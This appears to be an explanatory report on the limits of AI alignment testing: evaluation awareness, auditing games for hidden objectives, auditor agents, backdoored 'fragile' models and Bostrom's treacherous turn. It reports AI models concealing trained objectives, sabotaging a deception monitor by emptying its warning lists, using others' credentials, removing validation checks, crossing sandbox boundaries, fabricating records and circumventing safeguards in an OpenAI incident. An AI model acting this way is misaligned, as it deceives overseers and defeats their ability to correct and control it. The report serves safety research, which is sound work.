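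Realistic tests avoid this difficulty because they remove the clues without changing the model. Ivanov, a researcher who designs alignment tests, argues that it would be acceptable for models to suspect they are being tested, even in real use, as long as they cannot tell tests from real use. In the formula above, a high value of a does no harm if a is equally high in real use. Ivanov says he has made tests for scheming that are indistinguishable from production data, but this is his own assessment of his method.

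Building test scenarios from real material removes many clues that the model is being tested. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on transcripts of real work inside the company and supports them with realistic infrastructure. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 are the best evidence that this approach works, since the model showed about as little awareness of being tested in simulated conversations as in real ones.

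Those results come from chat, however. OpenAI warns that in agentic tasks, inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses can reveal the simulation even if the task came from a real user. Low awareness in chat is therefore weak evidence of low awareness in long agentic tasks.

Even a perfectly detailed test of a rare disaster leaves the model one clue, because the situation is improbable in real use. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's conversations is a test, and an opportunity to cause a disaster arises in one test in 100 but in only one real conversation in a million. A model that encounters such an opportunity is then about ten times as likely to be in a test as in real use, however realistic the details are. Realism therefore disguises tests of common situations, which developers can also observe after release, better than tests of the dangerous ones they most need to check beforehand.

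Developers also have to renew their tests because newer models may recognise a test environment as artificial when earlier ones did not. OpenAI says that more capable models are better at spotting synthetic data, inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour.

An old test can show progress that has not happened if newer models recognise it more often. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of the conversations they do not recognise as tests and in 2% of those they do. If the older model recognises 20% of the test conversations and the newer one 80%, their measured failure rates are 8.4% and 3.6%. The developer would report that failures had more than halved, although both models would fail in about 10% of real conversations if they did not mistake those for tests.

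To guard against this, a developer can measure recognition again for every new model, on both the test and a sample of real use, before comparing its test score with its predecessor's. But a detector shows only whether the model can recognise the test, and written reasoning may omit what the model has noticed. OpenAI therefore also recommends continually checking whether test results still match behaviour in deployment. A developer can complete that check for a new model only after people inside or outside the company have begun to use it.

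## Searching for hidden failures with audits

Most of the checks described so far work best when someone already suspects a particular failure. An audit is an open-ended search for misbehaviour that nobody has yet described. The auditor can try anything that might reveal a problem, and can also look inside the model or search its training data if the developer allows it.

Researchers measure how well audits work by playing auditing games. One group trains a model to have a particular fault, and people who do not know what the fault is try to find it.

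### A model trained to hide its objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built an auditing game around reward-model bias in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a model on documents describing biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and finally to avoid revealing this when asked. The model also exploited other biases from the documents, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. It had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly.

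A user who found chocolate in a recipe that doesn't normally include it might dismiss it as a quirk, but the auditors had to find the aim that connected many such quirks.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three worked out the objective. Between them, they used internal analysis, searches of the data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

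One team's failure is weak evidence that examining behaviour alone is not enough, because teams also differ in skill. But *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a second game with a similar result, in which auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

Auditors can examine a model's internals to find connections that its answers don't show. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a small number of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. An auditor can see which features are active when the model does something odd, then look for other texts that activate them. If a feature is active both when the model adds chocolate to a recipe and when it processes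 text about the biases of reward models, the auditor has good reason to investigate whether the two are connected.

An auditor can start from the same odd habit when searching the training data. Semantic search finds passages with a similar meaning even if the wording differs, so it can find text that describes or demonstrates the habit. In this game, the data included documents that described the biases outright, so a successful search came close to finding the answer written down. Ordinary feedback data contains examples of behaviour but seldom a description of the fault they will cause, so a search would usually find weaker clues, like the counts that linked formal vocabulary to unwanted code in Tülu 3.

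The game also introduced a way to get around training that teaches a model to keep a secret. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because training the assistant to conceal something may not affect what the model writes as the user. The auditor needs control over the raw text that goes into the model, which people using an ordinary chat window do not have.

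### How auditor agents work

Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and each audit takes them a lot of time. Developers have therefore built auditor agents, which are language models that carry out the search.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool of this kind. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a scenario. One example tests whether a model will try to protect its current goals. The auditor poses as a partner in a wealth management firm and asks the model, which is acting as an AI adviser, for recommendations. The adviser's files include a notice that an update the next day will make it favour high-risk investments for every client.

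The auditor model turns the instruction into a conversation. It writes the system prompt and the user's messages, invents tools for the tested model and makes up their results. It adapts after each reply, and if the tested model refuses, it can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 measures, such as deception of the user. Researchers read the most interesting transcripts and use what they learn to write better instructions.

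Early versions of Petri's auditor often asked leading questions or set up obviously artificial situations. Some stopped after one refusal, while others kept pressing the model until it misbehaved. Anthropic reduced these problems but did not eliminate them. Anthropic also found that current models are not especially good at inventing scenarios from scratch, so the tool works best with specific instructions. Petri can therefore explore many variations of the ideas people give it, but it is less likely to find failures unrelated to those ideas.

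Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made the scenarios harder for models to recognise as tests, partly by making opportunities to misbehave less obvious. Some models then took fewer unrequested actions, apparently because they overlooked the opportunities. An auditor could mistake this for better behaviour. The third version can run a model with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in deployment. Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to give people outside the company more reason to trust the tool's results.

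OpenAI described a similar method, adversarial auditing, in its December 2026 post on measuring alignment. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to explore how a model might misbehave. They change the task or its environment, observe what the model does and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI uses them to look for serious failures that are too rare to appear in routine use, that need conditions missing from its tests, or that would be too dangerous to wait for.

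These audits found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks and removing validation checks that blocked them. Models also tried to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and made up replacement records without telling the user. When OpenAI confirms a finding that its fixed tests missed, it adds a test for the behaviour and checks whether its safeguards would have caught it. The post does not report the auditors' success rate or how much searching each discovery took.

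The failure rate in an audit of this kind depends on which scenarios the researcher chooses, so it does not measure how often the failure occurs in real use. Suppose ten of 100 scenarios give a model a chance to deceive someone, and it does so in five of them, a deception rate of 5%. If the researcher adds 100 scenarios that all offer such a chance, and the model deceives someone in half of the new ones, the rate rises to 27.5% although the model is the same. Anthropic therefore advises people to use Petri's scores to compare models and not to read much into the absolute values.

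### How often automated auditors succeed

In July 2025 Anthropic had an agent play the game its human teams had played. Using chat, internal analysis and a search of the training data, the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

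If ten attempts each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time. But the attempts may fail for the same reasons, and someone still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Anthropic used this game while developing the agent, so the 42% may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model.

The internal tools and the data search were essential to winning. In one run, the agent used an internal tool to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it in conversation. Another agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours in other models, but it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

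AuditBench covers many more kinds of fault. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. For example, one version always flattered the user, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned their behaviour from example chats and others from invented documents that described it.

The team then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Without this training, models that had learned from documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those that had learned from chats on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%. Combining two ways to plant each behaviour with two ways to conceal it produced 56 models.

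The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could name up to ten suspected behaviours at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri's standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| A version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
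| Many replies whose opening words a helper model had chosen | 51.6% |
| Many messages written by the model in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The three best tools used a helper model to write varied prompts and return all the results at once. When the agent had to apply the same techniques by itself, it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it.

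The agent's success depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% of the time with models that learned it from chats and received the stronger training. On this hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested these tools only on the easiest models would trust them far too much.

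Behaviours that appeared in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion, were easy to find by chatting, but those that appeared only under certain conditions were harder. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, and the agent rarely noticed this in conversation. But when the model had to write messages in the user's role, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

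Tools that read the model's internals gave mixed results. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs using chat alone, and in eight of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. On average, though, the internal tools made the agent slightly less successful with the models that had received the stronger concealment training. Such tools were essential in Anthropic's earlier game, so their value seems to depend on the model and on who is using them. None of the AuditBench tools let the agent search the training data.

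Sometimes the agent had the evidence but still reached the wrong conclusion. Petri's summaries of one model described its growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but agents mistook this for sycophancy. In runs where the agent read Petri's summaries, it also questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, might make better use of the same tools.

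How often an audit finds a fault depends on the kind of fault, even among similar ones. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in medical models. It found racial bias most often and age bias least often. When it worked from outputs alone, it was also more successful with models whose outputs stated the bias more often.

### Testing how easily a model learns a fault

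An auditor who can retrain a model can also use finetuning to test for a suspected behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a small fraction of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour under some hidden condition should need less training to show it everywhere than a model that lacks it.

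Researchers first tried limited training on five small models that misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved versions. Limited training distinguished all five, even though it did not use the system prompt that triggered the misbehaviour. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, using examples related to the hidden behaviour but not exactly matching it.

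The method has also worked on a fault that nobody planted. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. The team's test prompts showed no sign of this, although an earlier large automated search had found prompts that did. When the team let only 5% of the trainable parameters change, made-up code execution reached 64% of the level it reached when all of them could change. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which the earlier search had not found.

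This method is better for confirming a suspected fault than for finding an unknown one, because the auditor must supply examples. It also does not show what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method misses a fault or raises a false alarm, so a developer could not yet rely on a negative result.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Nearly all of these success rates come from faults that researchers planted. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, since narrow training tends to leave a small, recognisable change in the model's internals, while a habit that grew out of many datasets and rewards may be more diffuse. But the AuditBench models were also trained to hide their faults, which may make those faults harder to find. Most models with accidental faults have had no such training. OpenAI's models, for example, had not been trained to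 hide their habit of mentioning goblins.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that results with planted faults carry over to faults that were not planted. The study tested three tools for reading a model's internals, including sparse autoencoders, that had helped in earlier auditing games. An agent saw a conversation in which a model had behaved unexpectedly and had to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. Their output often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

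The tools could still be useful in an audit, because predicting the effect of a change is a different task from searching for an unknown fault. But the study also shows a way to investigate natural failures without looking inside the model. For each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations, an agent reads 30 responses and picks out something unexpected. It then edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes.

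In one case, Gemma-3-27B was given a short function that produced random numbers, and 26 of its 30 responses stated the wrong range. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses contained the error, so the original names had been causing it. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars, but this method can only explain a failure that appears in the sampled responses.

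OpenAI's results show that audits find natural failures. However, nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so nobody can calculate what share of them an audit has found. Researchers know the total when they plant the faults themselves, but it is somewhat uncertain whether planted faults resemble natural ones.

### What an unsuccessful search is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability p that a model has a certain kind of hidden fault, and an audit would find such a fault with probability d. If the audit never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the probability that the fault is there falls to

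p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

If p is 20% and d is 58%, the best overall rate in AuditBench, an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability of a hidden fault to 9.5%. If d is 22%, the average for the hardest models, the probability falls to 16%. If nobody has measured d, the developer cannot tell how reassuring the result is. The AuditBench rates are generous estimates of d, because the agent had ten guesses and did not have to say which was right. It would also have offered guesses about a model with no planted fault.

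Anthropic has tested its own release audit in this way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless versions for comparison. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit, using the same settings as before a real release. A researcher who normally helps run these audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

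He identified all five models correctly. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored other models for deception. It stopped the crashes by emptying the program's lists of warning signs, so the monitor would no longer detect anything.

Petri's overall scores and summary flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained evidence against the other two, but the agent left it out when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder problems. The researcher found this evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

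Five correct answers are a small sample, since someone guessing at random between two labels would get all five right about 3% of the time. The researcher also knew he was looking for sabotage, which made his task easier than an open-ended search. The saboteurs had not learned to hide their sabotage or to behave well in tests. Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that their audit would probably catch a current Claude model that sabotaged the company openly.

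If a model deliberately worked a little below its ability and made mistakes that looked honest, there might be no transcript that showed it was doing so on purpose. Auditors would have to examine its average performance over many tasks, and Anthropic has not yet seen its auditing agents do this effectively.

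## What a clean early record proves

A clean record counts in a model's favour only to the extent that a faulty model would probably have spoiled it. The formula for an unsuccessful audit therefore also applies to release tests and to the first weeks of use. If there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious latent failure, and the tests would reveal such a failure 5% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to

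(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 9.5%.

If the tests would reveal the failure 95% of the time, the chance that it is present despite a clean record falls to about 0.6%, though the test results look the same in both cases.

The 10% is a judgement that people will disagree about, and weak tests hardly narrow the disagreement. If two colleagues start at 1% and 50%, the weaker tests move them to 0.95% and 49%, while the stronger ones move them to 0.05% and 4.8%.

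A developer can make up for weak tests by running more of them if each has an independent chance of revealing the failure. With a 5% chance each, 59 such tests would together reveal it about 95% of the time. But tests tend to share blind spots, such as failures that appear only in long conversations. The table keeps the 10% prior and assumes that the tests eventually reveal every failure outside the blind spots.

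| Share of possible failures in the blind spot | Chance of a latent failure after any number of passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | at least 0.1% |
| 10% | at least 1.1% |
| 50% | at least 5.3% |
| 90% | at least 9.1% |

If the tests cannot detect half of the possible failures, even a million more passes cannot lower the chance that the system has a failure below 5.3%. With a new kind of test that halves this blind spot, enough passes could lower the chance to 2.7%. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026) points out that tests are still informative about models that can detect when they are being tested, since a pass shows that a model is one of those that behave well under test conditions.

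### Testing until something passes

A model that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of passing 100 independent tests (0.98^100). If a developer has ten such candidates and tests each one separately, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.133)^10 ≈ 76%.

The developer can then release a model with a perfect score that is no better than the nine it rejected.

A pass is weaker evidence when a developer tests several models and reports only that at least one passed. Suppose a developer thinks its training method is equally likely to produce models with a 2% failure rate or a 0.1% failure rate. If it trains one model and the model passes, the chance that the rate is 0.1% rises to 87%. If it trains ten and learns only that at least one passed, the chance rises to just 57%. A full report showing that only one of the ten passed would all but rule out the 0.1% rate. Outsiders who see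 only the released model's score do not know how many others the developer tried.

The same thing happens when a developer keeps adjusting and retesting one model until it passes. Even if the adjustments do nothing, a model with a 2% failure rate will pass on about the eighth attempt, on average, and the adjustments will appear to have worked. A further 100 tests with fresh prompts would have an 87% chance of revealing a failure in the model that passed. Repeating the prompts it has just passed would be much less useful.

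Selecting a model by its test results leaves the model unchanged, but training against the tests changes it to fit them. Suppose a model has a 2% failure rate in use, spread evenly across 100 kinds of prompt, and the tests cover 20 of them. If training fixes only those 20, the tests will show no failures, but the true rate will fall only to 1.6%. The tests will also have lost most of their value, because the model would now pass them whether or not it had learned anything more general.

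Training on failures is still worthwhile, and sometimes the model learns the general lesson. To find out whether it has, the developer has to keep some tests out of both training and decisions about training. An engineer who never trains on the test prompts but chooses the training settings that score best on them is also fitting the model to the test, though more slowly.

### When users, tools and tasks change

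A record describes how a particular model behaved in particular surroundings. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) criticise the field for mostly scoring a model's outputs on fixed inputs and then using the scores to support claims about deployment.

Even a small change to a system can undo most of what a clean record proved. After 10,000 clean tests, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.03%. If the developer then adds a tool that the model uses in 1% of conversations, the earlier tests set no limit for those conversations. In principle the model could fail in all of them, so the limit for the whole service rises to about 1%. This worst case is implausible if the tool is a calculator, but more plausible if it lets the model send emails or spend money.

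A clean record with early users may not hold for new ones, because early users are often employees or enthusiasts, who may be more forgiving than the general public and better at noticing mistakes. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during longer tasks, which a test lasting a few minutes would not have revealed.

A predecessor's clean record is a poor guide to a more capable model. A model may stay within its limits because it is disposed to follow them or because it cannot find a way around them, and its record will be the same in both cases. If inability kept the record clean, people may trust the successor because of that record even though it may be able to get around the limits.

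### Failures after an update

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, 2026). This means the tests apply to the model people use. But developers often update their models, and customers fine-tune them.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that if the tester sees only inputs and outputs, even unlimited testing before an update cannot guarantee good behaviour after it.

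A small example shows why. Two programs calculate an answer by multiplying the input x by two weights, u and v. In program A both weights are 1. In program B, u is 10 and v is 0.1. Both programs return x for every input, so no test can tell them apart. Now train each program for one step on a single example, in which the input is 1 and the correct answer is 2. With squared error and a step size of 0.1, each weight changes by 0.1 × the error × the other weight:

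A: u = 1.1 and v = 1.1, so the answer becomes 1.21.

B: u = 10.01 and v = 1.1, so the answer becomes about 11.

Program A has moved a little towards the correct answer, while program B has overshot it by 9. This difference was already in their weights during the tests, but the tests could not detect it.

The proof does the same with matrices. If two successive layers of a network multiply their input by W₁ and then W₂, replacing these matrices with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix, leaves every answer unchanged because A and its inverse cancel out. But the next training step has a different effect. Bakman and colleagues show how to choose A so that one step on given data, however harmless, makes the network return a chosen forbidden answer to a chosen question. The number of such answers a layer can hide grows roughly in proportion to its width.

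The theorem assumes that the model makes some error on the update data, since otherwise the step would change nothing, and that certain vectors in the calculation are neither aligned nor at right angles. The proof covers squared error and an update to two linear layers with the rest of the network frozen, although Bakman and colleagues expect it to extend to many other error measures. Most importantly, the choice of A depends on the update data and the step size, so the theorem establishes that every robust model has a fragile twin but does not show that ordinary training would ever produce one.

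To test the idea on language models, the team trained fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The training rewarded good behaviour in the current model and bad behaviour in the model that one more training step would produce. That step used 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The table gives the results for Llama. The forgotten facts are about invented authors, and a score of 1 means the model reveals them.

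| Version and update | Safe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | Correct answers to trivia questions | Score for revealing forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before any update | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary, after the 32 Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0 |
| Fragile, before any update | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0 |
| Fragile, after the 32 Alpaca examples | 8.5% | 6.2% | 1 |
| Fragile, after other Alpaca examples | 9.4% | 8.1% | 1 |
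| Fragile, after a different instruction set (Dolly) | 22.3% | 52.6% | 1 |
| Fragile, after mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0 |

The hidden behaviour could still appear when the update used examples other than the original 32, but it mostly stayed hidden when the data were very different. It also depended on the size of the step. With steps a tenth as large, the team could not build a working demonstration, because the models either misbehaved before the update or changed little after it.

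These experiments are weak evidence about ordinary updates. Bakman and colleagues built the failures deliberately and do not claim that standard training commonly produces them. Their ordinary models were generally stable. Mistral's share of safe answers to harmful requests, for example, fell at most from 85.2% to 78.6%. But each of these updates was a single step, and real fine-tuning involves many. Bakman and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards, especially when the data were unusual or the training went on too long. In one of those studies, overtraining on ten harmless examples was enough. Milder versions of the problem may therefore occur unintentionally.

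They also concede that their fragile language models, unlike the networks in the proof, did not behave exactly like the originals, so a sufficiently thorough test might have caught them. They reply that someone could add the items of any fixed test to the training data, so that the model behaves well on those items and stays fragile.

For most updates, the remedy is to test the updated model, which the theorem does not rule out. Developers routinely do this for their own updates, but it is harder for the many versions that customers make. It would be harder still for a model that kept learning from its conversations, because it would soon differ from the version that passed the tests.

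### Bostrom's treacherous turn

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a more troubling way that a good record can mislead, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Bostrom, a philosopher, imagines that self-driving cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they become smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox, where it cooperates, and does so more convincingly as its intelligence grows. They release it, and once it is strong enough, it begins to pursue goals they never intended.

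An AI with unintended goals that is still too weak to resist its developers has good reason to cooperate, because they might otherwise shut it down or change it. An AI with the intended goals would also cooperate. Good behaviour is about equally likely in both cases, so it is weak evidence of which goals the AI has. A longer or improving record does not help, because a more capable AI is better both at being helpful and at appearing helpful.

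Bostrom adds that the turn does not require deceit. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving useful answers and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its early good behaviour depended on a limit to its abilities that later disappeared.

Bostrom's argument has drawn objections because it seems to make good behaviour worthless as evidence. Danaher (2015), in *Why ai doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters*, compares Bostrom with philosophers of religion who answer the problem of evil by saying that God may have reasons beyond human understanding. On their view, no amount of apparently pointless suffering can count against God's goodness, just as good behaviour never seems to count against hidden hostility on Bostrom's. Anyone who accepted his argument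 would have to suspect every well-behaved AI, including those already in use.

This objection is strongest if every unsafe AI would pretend to be safe. If only some would, good behaviour is still informative, and pretence acts like the blind spot in the earlier table. Suppose an AI has a 10% prior chance of being unsafe. If one in ten unsafe AIs could and would pretend, good behaviour can lower that chance to no less than 1.1%. If nine in ten would, the limit is 9.1%. Bostrom and his critics then disagree about how common pretence would be, which is a question evidence can inform.

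*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of a later book with a similar message, accepts that nobody can be expected to produce a hostile superintelligence as proof. But it objects that a theory is in effect unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none that anyone can test on earlier ones. Bostrom's argument can at least partly meet this demand for testable predictions. Before an AI can pretend flawlessly, it should go through a stage in which it tries to and is sometimes caught, and it should behave better when it believes someone is watching.

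The evidence on that second prediction is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some tests when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, but the six models that OpenAI compared did worse in tests than in real work. Neither result shows that a model was waiting for testing to end before misbehaving. To have a reason to wait, a model must also have a goal that it can achieve only after the test, and it is not clear that training on separate tasks produces such goals.

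### The long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a good record did not carry over to a more capable model. The company had built a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI let some employees use it under monitoring, the model behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

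When earlier models hit a restriction, they usually stopped and reported back to the user. The new model often kept trying and sometimes got around the restriction. In some cases each step looked acceptable on its own, so controls that checked one action at a time did not detect what the model was working towards.

This is closer to Bostrom's version without deceit than to his version with it. In at least one incident, the model openly told the user that it was getting around a safeguard. The earlier models seem to have had a better record partly because they gave up easily, so their record is no guide to how a more persistent model will behave.

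OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, made it easier for users to follow what the model was doing, and added a monitor that looks at the whole course of a task and can pause it. It then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

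OpenAI gives no figures for any of this, and the record covers only a few weeks of limited use. The replays also tested the safeguards on the same kinds of incident that had prompted OpenAI to add them. The model acts partly at random and OpenAI could not reconstruct every situation perfectly, so good behaviour in a replay may just have been luck. OpenAI does report that improving the model's results on the new tests also made it behave more safely in real use, which would mean it learned something that applied beyond the tests. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the monitor.

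Developers can build tests from incidents without having to imagine the failures first. The situations come from real work, so they include its length and awkward details. These tests cannot cover failures that have not happened yet or that nobody noticed. A developer with 20 incidents could train on 12 and test on the other eight. Better behaviour on those eight would be good evidence that the model had learned more than how to avoid 12 specific mistakes.

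### Releasing in stages

OpenAI concluded from this experience that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, and that developers should therefore give access to a model gradually, watch it closely and be ready to withdraw it. Early users then provide the evidence from real tasks that the tests lacked, and fewer people are harmed if something goes wrong.

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and a failure occurs in one in 1,000. The staff recognise the problem after 50 cases and need two days to withdraw the model.

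| | Full release | Release to 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Time until the staff recognise the problem | about an hour | 5 days |
| Failures during the two-day withdrawal | 2,000 | 20 |
| Total failures | 2,050 | 70 |

The small release takes much longer to reveal the problem but causes about a thirtieth of the harm, because fewer failures occur while the staff respond.

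A rare failure can easily go undetected during such a stage. If it occurs once in a million conversations, the 1% release will produce one case every 100 days on average, and the chance of seeing none in two weeks is about 87%. After full release, it will happen about once a day. Developers can lengthen the stage, but then customers wait longer for the model, and competitors may release theirs without a similar delay.

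Staged release also depends on someone noticing the failures. The GPT-4o update flattered so many people that they noticed within two days, but other failures take much longer to detect. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, lists three incidents from 2026. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified the Australian authorities of a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one involving Gemini. The executive's company has a commercial interest in the subject, and a late notification doesn't necessarily mean a late detection. Even so, a developer who moves to the next stage after two weeks with no known failures may have missed one that already happened.

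Stopping a model can be much faster than discovering that it needs to be stopped. OpenAI can now halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. That limits further harm but does not undo what has already happened. In one of the incidents, the long-running model published a research result outside the company without permission. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other people had already used it in their own work. The consequences were harmless in this case, but they would not be if a model published someone's medical records or instructions for a weapon.

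Developers have begun to apply the same reasoning before release. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During training, when the company knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it keeps its most advanced models off the live internet. OpenAI goes further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

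None of these stages offers much protection against the deceptive AI that Bostrom had in mind. It would cooperate with the researchers, then the employees, then the first customers, and its record would improve at each stage.
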